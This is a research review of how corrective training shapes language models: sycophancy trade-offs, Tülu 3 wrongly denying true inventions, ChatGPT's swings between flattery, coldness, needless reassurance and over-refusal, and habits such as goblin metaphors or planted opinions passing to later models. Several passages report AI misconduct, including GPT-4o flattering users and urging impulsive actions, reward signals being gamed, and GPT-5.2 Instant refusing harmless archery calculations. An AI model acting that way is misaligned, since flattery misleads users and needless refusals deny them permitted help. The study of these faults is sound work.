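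$$P(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid\text{not }X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

They then compare this with the probability that the model actually gives after seeing the evidence, with and without a user's opinion.

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 30%, then sees evidence it considers 80% likely if X is true and 20% likely if X is false. It should raise its estimate to about 63%. If it rises only to 50% on its own, but to 60% when the user favours X, sycophancy has brought it closer to the right figure. Removing only the sycophancy would make this model less accurate. Atwell and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reason, and found that the effect of sycophancy on error depended on whether a model tended to adjust its estimates too much or too little. A developer who measures only sycophancy can't tell which kind of model they are correcting.

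### Does room to reason remove the trade-off?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's commercial models had to reply with a single letter. Lee tested whether the length of the reply matters, by asking four open models multiple-choice questions and then objecting to every answer without giving a reason. If a model starts with accuracy a, abandons a share k of its correct answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

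$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak$$

When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points because it had started with more correct answers than wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Training that stopped it from ever changing an answer would have preserved its correct answers but also prevented that gain.

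Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal state to predict which wrong answers the model would fix. When replies were short, the same classifier helped predict which correct answers the model would abandon, as expected if both behaviours come from one general tendency to switch answers. With full replies, the classifier no longer helped.

This suggests that some of the trade-off appears only when models can't finish reasoning. The steering results are consistent with that. In a test with no room to reason, steering cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee hasn't shown, however, that a correction becomes selective when models can reason. When one model was allowed longer replies, steering it worked no better than adding a random vector. The objections also contained no evidence, so the repairs measure how often models reconsider rather than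 how well they update rationally.

Instructions against sycophancy can also make a model hedge. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested the effect of adding such an instruction to questions that included a user's false belief. With reasoning switched off, 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's turned into expressions of uncertainty. Reasoning made this less common. A test that counts only wrong answers would miss this change, even though the user no longer gets the correct answer.

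### Denying true inventions

The clearest link between training against sycophancy and a later fault comes from Tülu 3, the model that denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its SFT data included CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that, according to Murray and colleagues, taught the model to push back against users, reject false premises and generally be less sycophantic. About 250 of the prompts asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, and every answer denied that the person had invented it.

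Those 250 examples made up less than 0.03% of the roughly 940,000 in the SFT data. They were all correct, but their questions all had the same form and the same kind of false premise. A model could learn from them to check whether the person named was the real inventor, or simply to deny the premise whenever a question asks when someone invented something. The second rule fits the examples just as well and requires no knowledge of history.

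The ablations mentioned earlier support this explanation. When Murray and colleagues trained models on fewer denials of false inventions, or added questions about true ones, the models denied fewer true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. In this case, at least, the developers could have kept the correction and avoided most of the mistaken denials.

The rest of CoCoNot contributed too. Removing the whole set lowered models' background rate of denial, even when the researchers put the invention questions back. The examples that taught disagreement in general and those about inventors seem to have reinforced each other, so checking either group alone could underestimate the problem.

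Tülu 3 was less likely to deny a true invention when any earlier exchange came before the question, even if that exchange was itself a denial. The training examples had been single questions, and a longer conversation did not resemble them. The fault may therefore appear more often in tests that use one isolated question than in ordinary use.

Claude Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a similar problem with arithmetic. It answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never answered no in 20 attempts at "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It could clearly do the sums, because when it rejected 5+8=13, it gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The resemblance to Tülu 3 suggests that training to disagree spread too far here as well, but outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's training data.

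## Why did ChatGPT's tone and refusals swing between releases?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its training data private, but it has published a fairly detailed record of changes to ChatGPT's manner. An update in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. In August, users complained that the next model, GPT-5, was cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. By early 2026, users were complaining that GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model used for most everyday chats, fussed over people's feelings and refused harmless requests. OpenAI reduced both behaviors in March.

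OpenAI has confirmed that complaints prompted several of the changes. It also looks as if each fix caused the next fault, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its accounts, and other explanations fit at every step.

### The flattering update

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But the updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

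During RL, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

An invented example shows how that can happen. The main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 1.2 points higher. The frank answer still wins by 0.8 points if only one new signal is added, but the flattering answer wins by 0.4 if both are. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and some of the changes weren't rewards, such as fresher data and a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats. OpenAI says this memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

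A few days before that longer account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, not whether the advice turned out well. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would have looked better there too.

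On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Unlike a model trained further to remove a fault, the restored version had never gone through the faulty round of training, so it couldn't contain any residue of it.

### Why did GPT-5 seem cold?

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* listed less sycophancy among its main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the card's figures. On prompts chosen to elicit flattery, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so the reduction went well beyond undoing that update.

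Eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional". The new version added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy on the same internal tests, but didn't say whether it had retrained the model or changed its instructions.

Training against flattery could have caused the coldness. If it taught the model to avoid ordinary courtesies as well as empty praise, that would be an overcorrection. But GPT-5 was also a new model, and OpenAI described its default style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable", so some of the reserve may have been deliberate. Users had also grown used to GPT-4o, which OpenAI put back in the menu for all paying users within a week.

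The August adjustment suggests that a model can be warmer without being more sycophantic, at least by OpenAI's measure. It doesn't show whether the earlier training had removed warmth along with sycophancy. To test that, OpenAI would need to train two copies of GPT-5 that differed only in their training against sycophancy, and compare their warmth.

### From warmth to unwanted reassurance

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone over the next seven months. The table lists the main changes and what the company disclosed about how it made them.

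| Date | Change | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer | Not stated |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to users in distress | Training |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 becomes more conversational | New model version |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 keeps GPT-5.1's warmer tone | New model version |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | System prompt |
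| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded" | Not stated |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant drops needless caveats and reassurance | New model version |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "If you want…" | Not stated |

The February update also reached developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't normally apply there, so OpenAI probably changed the weights.

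For the October update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train the model to recognise distress and direct people to help. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI then made mental health and emotional dependence part of its standard safety checks, according to the *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

By March 2026, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant could be "cringe", meaning overbearing and quick to make unwarranted assumptions about how users felt. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling them they weren't broken, though they hadn't suggested they were.

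That reply might suit someone in crisis, so the distress training may have taught the model to overuse it. The safety scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about mental health, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 83.2% with GPT-5.1 Instant to 100% with GPT-5.2 Instant. But OpenAI hasn't connected the reassurance to the distress training. The warmer tone carried over from GPT-5.1 or the January system prompt could also have produced it. Running the same weights with the old and new prompts would show how much the prompt contributed.

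GPT-5.3 Instant kept most of the gain. Its mental health score was 98.5%, and its score for avoiding emotional dependence rose from 95.2% to 99.2%. If its replies were less reassuring, GPT-5.2's high scores didn't depend on the reassurance. But the change looks modest in OpenAI's example. The company praised GPT-5.3 Instant for going straight to the answer about dating in San Francisco, but the reply's first sentence was still a reassurance that there usually isn't anything wrong with people who struggle to date there.

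### Why would a model refuse a harmless request?

Safety training pairs many dangerous requests with refusals. These requests often contain alarming words, so a model can learn to refuse prompts containing those words, whatever the user wants. Researchers built the early tests XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) to catch this, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Tülu 3 made the same kind of mistake when it learned to deny any claim that someone had invented something.

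OpenAI's example from 2026 is a request for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant replied that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, because this could make a weapon more effective. It offered a physics lesson, a simulation or help with a story instead. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance, then started calculating. Both answers contained the same formula for the range of a projectile,

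$$R=\frac{v^2\sin(2\theta)}{g}$$

where v is the arrow's speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. GPT-5.2's caution therefore withheld very little. Anyone who knew their arrow's speed could have done the sum.

The words "trajectory" and "long-distance" may have triggered the caution, but one example can't show that. A better test would be to request the same calculation for an arrow, a golf ball and a javelin, with and without those words.

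GPT-5.2 also didn't refuse outright. OpenAI trains its GPT-5 models to give what it calls safe completions, which offer as much help as the model judges safe instead of either answering fully or refusing. The archery reply looks like a safe completion in which the model misjudged what was safe. It would pass a test that counted only outright refusals, even though it opened by explaining what the model wouldn't do.

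OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely, which means the model was too cautious by the company's own standard. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals", but it gave no refusal rate for either model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The safety scores in OpenAI's system cards don't show whether a model refuses too often. They measure the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's content policy, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. A faulty test can also mark acceptable answers as unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports a score of only 0.868 for hate speech, but OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Training a model to raise that score would have taught it to refuse legitimate translations.

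### Did safety suffer when OpenAI cut refusals?

In OpenAI's safety tests, a score of 1 means that no answer broke the policy. Some of GPT-5.3 Instant's scores were lower than GPT-5.2 Instant's, but when OpenAI retested both models two months later for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), some of the differences reversed.

| Category | March: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 | May: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 |
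|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926, 0.866 | 0.940, 0.857, 0.806 |
| Self-harm | 0.923, 0.895 | 0.936, 0.884, 0.878 |
| Graphic violence | 0.852, 0.781 | 0.766, 0.867, 0.703 |
| Violent crime | 0.965, 0.926 | 0.959, 0.925, 0.934 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.832, 0.921 | 0.947, 0.927, 0.957 |

The declines for sexual content and self-harm appear in both months. The decline for graphic violence became a rise, and the large improvement for non-violent crime became a small decline. The older GPT-5.1 Instant's score for non-violent crime changed even more, rising from 0.656 to 0.907. OpenAI had already retired that model from ChatGPT, so a change in the test or its grading seems more likely than a change in the model. A difference of a few points between two releases may therefore mean little.

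These scores also exaggerate how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI builds the tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it runs them without the finished product's safeguards, which include a filter for sexual content. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.3 Instant on real users. But leaving out the safeguards makes the tests more useful for studying training, because the results reflect the model alone.

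Cutting refusals could have caused the declines. If a model refuses requests that seem riskier than some threshold, raising the threshold prevents some wrongful refusals but also lets some harmful requests through. If OpenAI had done only that, all the scores should have fallen, but in March not all of them did. GPT-5.3 Instant's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, were also uneven. It scored 4.0 points higher than GPT-5.2 Instant on expressing doubt where the answer was truly uncertain, but 10.1 points lower on handling possible emergencies, especially on judging when to ask for more information before sending someone to get care. The model seems to have become more cautious in some situations and less cautious in others.

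Deliberately relaxing the rules could also lower scores. OpenAI was considering adult content at the time and told VentureBeat that it was working out how to "maximize user freedom" without lowering its safety standards (*GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*). But GPT-5.3 Instant didn't support adult content, and OpenAI called the lower score for sexual content a regression, so the company evidently hadn't intended the drop.

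In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant did worse again on sexual content and graphic violence, the only statistically significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant. These results don't apply to the current ChatGPT, which moved to GPT-6 models in October.

### Was it a pendulum?

To show that ChatGPT swung back and forth, OpenAI would need to measure the same behaviour in every release and find it on alternating sides of the target. It hasn't published such a series for tone. Its sycophancy scores compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the system card for GPT-5.3 Instant doesn't include any. The safety scores form a series, but the pattern varies by category. When OpenAI retested the four Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the scores for sexual content rose slightly and then fell (0.932, 0.940, 0.857 and 0.806), while those for graphic violence alternated (0.844, 0.766, 0.867 and 0.703). Even the alternating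 scores can't show an overshoot, because they measure only whether answers were too permissive, not whether they were too cautious.

Other habits drew the same complaint repeatedly. In March 2025, OpenAI noted that GPT-4o was using fewer emojis, but it was still removing "gratuitous emojis" when it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Three weeks later, it updated that model to write fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. The earlier corrections either fell short or didn't last, but none of them overshot.

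Opposite complaints can also come from different people. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, Tom's Guide reported an immediate backlash. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer said the model's clinical style had been "really transformative" for their work. The thread also includes a complaint that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers.

Suppose 100 users' preferred levels of warmth are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each complains if ChatGPT is more than 30 points away from their preference. If OpenAI sets the warmth at 60, 30 users complain that it is too warm and 10 that it is too cold. If OpenAI lowers it to 40, the numbers reverse and most complaints are that it is too cold, even though the change was moderate and both settings are equally close to the average preference. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI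 admitted that one default couldn't suit everyone. By the end of that year it had added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis.

Differences in taste can't explain all of these swings. OpenAI judged both the flattering GPT-4o and the over-cautious GPT-5.2 Instant to be failures by its own standards, and few users would want an assistant that encourages their impulsive decisions. But these were different kinds of failure, and more than seven months and several new models separated them.

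The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is the most plausible case of a fix causing a new fault, because OpenAI confirmed that it had worked to reduce sycophancy and that users then found the model too reserved. It is less clear that distress training caused the unwanted reassurance, since the warmer tone and the January prompt are equally plausible causes. Another possible case came in June 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to adapt when users push back "instead of repeating its original approach". The repetition resembles the stubbornness that training against sycophancy produced in small open models, but OpenAI didn't say why the model had repeated itself.

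## How does a trained habit pass from one model to the next?

OpenAI has traced one small habit across several releases, though it never showed that one fix to ChatGPT's tone caused the next fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style. The habit outlasted the feature that produced it and turned up in a model that never had that feature. That makes it a well-documented residue of earlier training, though not an overcorrection, since nobody was trying to correct a bias.

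### A reward for playful language

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. OpenAI found that after GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often than before. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

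A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio between its rate and everyone else's is

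$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

The prompt explains some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making the habit stronger with each release. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during RL, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. The words themselves may not have raised the scores, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself made a difference.

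OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In an invented example, if mentions tripled from 20 to 60 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might also triple from 0.25 to 0.75 per thousand other answers, where they would still be rare. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, though only a training run without the reward could rule out some other cause that raised both rates.

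Outsiders had little chance of working out where the goblin habit came from. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a guess that it came from heavy RL on programming problems, because engineers like to call strange bugs "cursed". The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to say "goblin" in single-message chats, with and without the Codex system prompt. A habit can be too rare for one tester to reproduce and still be obvious across millions of conversations.

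### From one model's answers to the next model's lessons

OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature.
3. RL makes such answers more likely, so creatures appear in more of the answers that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model trained on them produces creatures even more readily.

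The habit can pass between models when one model's saved answers are used to train another, even if the second model never received the original reward. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A model's saved answers can pass on much of what it learned in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the answers that Qwen3 1.7B wrote to mathematics and logic problems during 1,000 steps of RL. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate those answers, both right and wrong, in their original order and without using the rewards. On four tests, the copy's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the RL-trained model's, on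 average, throughout training.

On a set of logic puzzles, the base model scored 71.9 points below the RL-trained model, but repeated training on only the last of the 1,000 batches narrowed the gap to 0.9 points. The batches' order also mattered, because the answers the model imitated last had the most influence. When the copy saw the batches in reverse, its score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70%, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the oldest answers.

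Sheng and colleagues measured accuracy, but the loss that SFT minimises doesn't distinguish skill from style. If a model π wrote the answers and a model q is learning from them, the average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log q(y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\text{constant}$$

The KL term measures how far q's probabilities are from π's and is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when q writes exactly as π did, with the same share of correct answers and the same share of goblins.

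In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether imitation alone strengthens a habit. They gave small models a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism about luck, and had each model answer everyday questions. They trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers, had that copy write new ones, and repeated the process. With enough examples, a trait could survive 20 rounds at about the same strength. Traits rarely grew stronger, and small changes in the setup could prevent the growth. In one setting, optimism about luck grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost vanished by the sixth round when it had learned from 26.

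Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO. They started each round from the previous model's weights and trained the new model to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. Traits often grew from round to round, in some runs to an extreme. They mostly did not grow when each round started from the original model.

So imitation alone probably doesn't explain OpenAI's loop. The reward may also influence which answers get reused. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a creature, and a developer picks SFT examples by a score that makes creature answers twice as likely to be chosen. About 4% of the chosen examples will contain a creature, as will about 4% of the answers from a model that imitates them perfectly. Another round of the same selection raises this to almost 8%. With random selection, the rate would stay at 2%. OpenAI hasn't said how it chose the examples,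 or whether GPT-5.5's training continued from an earlier model's weights.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

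The Nerdy prompt can't explain this increase, so the habit must have been in GPT-5.5's weights. How it got there is less clear. The model could have inherited it from the old answers in the SFT data, but GPT-5.5's own RL may also have used the faulty reward before OpenAI removed it. In that case the model would have partly relearned the habit. OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates the two routes.

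Retraining takes time, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where its employees had noticed the problem immediately. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the prompt was in a file OpenAI had published on GitHub.

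The instruction makes creatures less likely while it is in the prompt, but it doesn't change the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creatures back. Developers who use GPT-5.5 with a different system prompt don't get the ban either, and any answers the model writes without it could carry the habit into another training set. The ban also covers every animal, although OpenAI had found that most mentions of frogs were fine, so a model that followed it too strictly could avoid useful examples.

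### Opinions hidden in arithmetic

A search for "goblin" can find the training examples that contain that verbal tic. Opinions are harder to catch because the next model can learn them from answers that don't mention them.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the study that trained political and other opinions into small models, also used those models as teachers for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller student model on a larger model's answers. The researchers chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers that were trained with the same methods but leaned in opposite directions, such as one towards Democrats and one towards Republicans.

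Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets: WinoGrande (working out what a sentence refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers then used SFT to train students on those answers alone. For WinoGrande and MMLU, an answer was a single number or letter. No student saw an opinion question during this training.

The students then answered the opinion questions. The preference gap is the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured the first group, minus the score of the student whose teacher favoured the second. Because the two students differ only in their teachers, any general effect of distillation should cancel out. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points for questions covered by the teachers' opinion training and for questions left out of it.

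| Model | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (student) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (student) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B (student) | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student, question set and training path, but it was small. On the covered questions, the students picked up 2% to 9% of the difference between their teachers.

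Some of this could be a habit of choosing certain option numbers, which the opinion training had also taught. Depending on the teacher, between 13% and 95% of its WinoGrande answers were "1", when the right share was 51%. A student could copy that habit and then apply it to survey questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because opinions also passed through MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and through GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out their working.

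Developers normally choose a teacher that is better than the student, but the teachers in this experiment had trained only on opinions. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 68.9% to 29.6% after it learned from them. The experiment can't show whether a stronger teacher would pass on its opinions more or less effectively.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Preference training can transfer much more of a habit. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied public checkpoints of the 7B version of OLMo 3. They asked each checkpoint 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?". After supervised fine-tuning, the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers. The rate rose to 32% after direct preference optimization and stayed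 about the same after reinforcement learning.

In about half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, so that the student would learn from the difference in quality. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to a user. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, the student gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the tiny model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

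Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation. Only 11 showed a user correcting a fact, and the model did not back down in any of those. On the surface, the data also discourage sycophancy, which counts against another possible explanation, the general preference for answers that agree with the user that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found in reward models. Preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%), and when only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time.

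The structure of DPO suggests how it got through anyway. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{preferred model}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected model}}(y)}$$

An answer scores well if the first model would be likely to write it and the second wouldn't. Training therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, including how the first model handles objections that never appear in the data. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

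SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones produced at least as large an increase as DPO. This fits the small transfer in the distillation experiment, which used only SFT, although the two studies measured different traits.

Filtering the data did little to reduce sycophancy because the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, starting with those that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy, and it didn't fall. Training on a random 75,000 pairs still produced the full effect. Changing which models wrote the answers had a larger effect. Tülu 3's original DPO data drew on many models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy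 rate more than doubled.

The experiment with swapped labels is the closest of these results to an inherited overcorrection. A developer worried about sycophancy could choose preferred answers from a model that rarely gives in to pressure, and produce a student that almost never does. That student might also reject justified corrections, as some of the models trained to resist pressure did, but the experiment measured only whether the student gave in.

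### Could a model inherit a demographic or safety overcorrection?

These experiments make it plausible that a model which favours women in hiring, or refuses harmless requests, could pass that behaviour on through answers that look unremarkable. But the traits inherited in the experiments were a verbal tic, planted opinions and ordinary sycophancy, none of which began as an overcorrection.

In the study of planted opinions, the teachers' scores on standard tests of social bias did not consistently follow the changes in their opinions, so opinions aren't a safe guide to demographic bias either. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured such bias more directly, by repeatedly training models on synthetic text and testing how well they recognised people's occupations from short biographies. The gap between men and women generally widened over the rounds, before the models' general knowledge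 declined much. This demographic bias grew through reused text, but it was an ordinary gender bias rather than a reversed one.

An inherited reversal could also be too small to detect. The largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit was Llama 3.1 8B's 3.01-point preference for Black names. If a student model inherited 2% to 9% of that gap, as the students did with opinions, its own gap would be between 0.06 and 0.27 points. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of recent models could rule out only gaps larger than about half a point. Preference training might pass on far more, but hiring decisions may not transfer at the same rate as opinions or sycophancy.

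A direct test would start with two copies of a teacher model, one with fairness training known to have reversed a hiring bias and one without it. Researchers would train a student on each copy's answers to unrelated questions, then give both students the same hiring test. The same design would work with a teacher that had learned to refuse too much.

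## How can an auditor tell which training stage produced a behaviour?

A model can pick up a habit from web text, another model's answers, preference pairs or a reward, and the finished model may look the same in each case. To find the stage responsible, an auditor can compare models by release date, compare a base model with its tuned version, test the checkpoint after every stage, or rerun the training with something changed. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it but requires more access to the model and its training.

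### Comparing released models

Anyone who can use a developer's models can test them in order of release. As in the hiring audit of OpenAI's models, this can show that a behaviour changed between releases, but not which training stage changed it.

Chance is another problem. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten copies of Pythia 410M, a small open model, that differed only in their random training seed. Their overall scores on the stereotype test CrowS-Pairs varied by 3.94 points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Two releases could differ by that much even if the developer changed nothing that matters.

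### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

A tuned model and its base model share the same pretraining, so a real difference between them must come from post-training. But the two are hard to compare fairly, because tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks whose turn it is, and because a base model may not answer the question and so appear unbiased.

*Represented but misread* handles this by giving both models the same plain text. Its main comparisons also exclude any test in which a model puts less than 30% of its probability on the permitted answers. Two Gemma 3 base models fell below that threshold, at 18% and 25%, when judging whether negated statements were true.

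Showing a base model some example questions with answers also helps, but the model may copy their layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore uses two versions of the same three examples, one with lists and emphasis and one without. Examples don't always work. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often failed to give valid answers to BBQ, a question-answering test of bias, even after seeing five examples.

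In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models from five families on identical prompts. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that C is the answer. A model "caved" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

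The base version of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer 11 times, and the tuned version did so about 5,950 times. In three other model families, the base model did so 1% to 4% as often as the tuned one. These ratios may exaggerate the effect of tuning, because the base models may have given fewer correct answers that they could then abandon.

Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. Its base model caved 5,580 times and its tuned version 3,680. This may be because Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. If so, a base model can already have behaviours that came from another model's post-training.

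Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of caving inside the models. They averaged a tuned model's internal states when it caved (μ_caved) and when it resisted (μ_resisted), and used the difference as a direction:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{caved}}-\mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{caved}}-\mu_{\text{resisted}}\rVert}$$

On new datasets, the tuned models' positions along this direction separated the two cases with average scores between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

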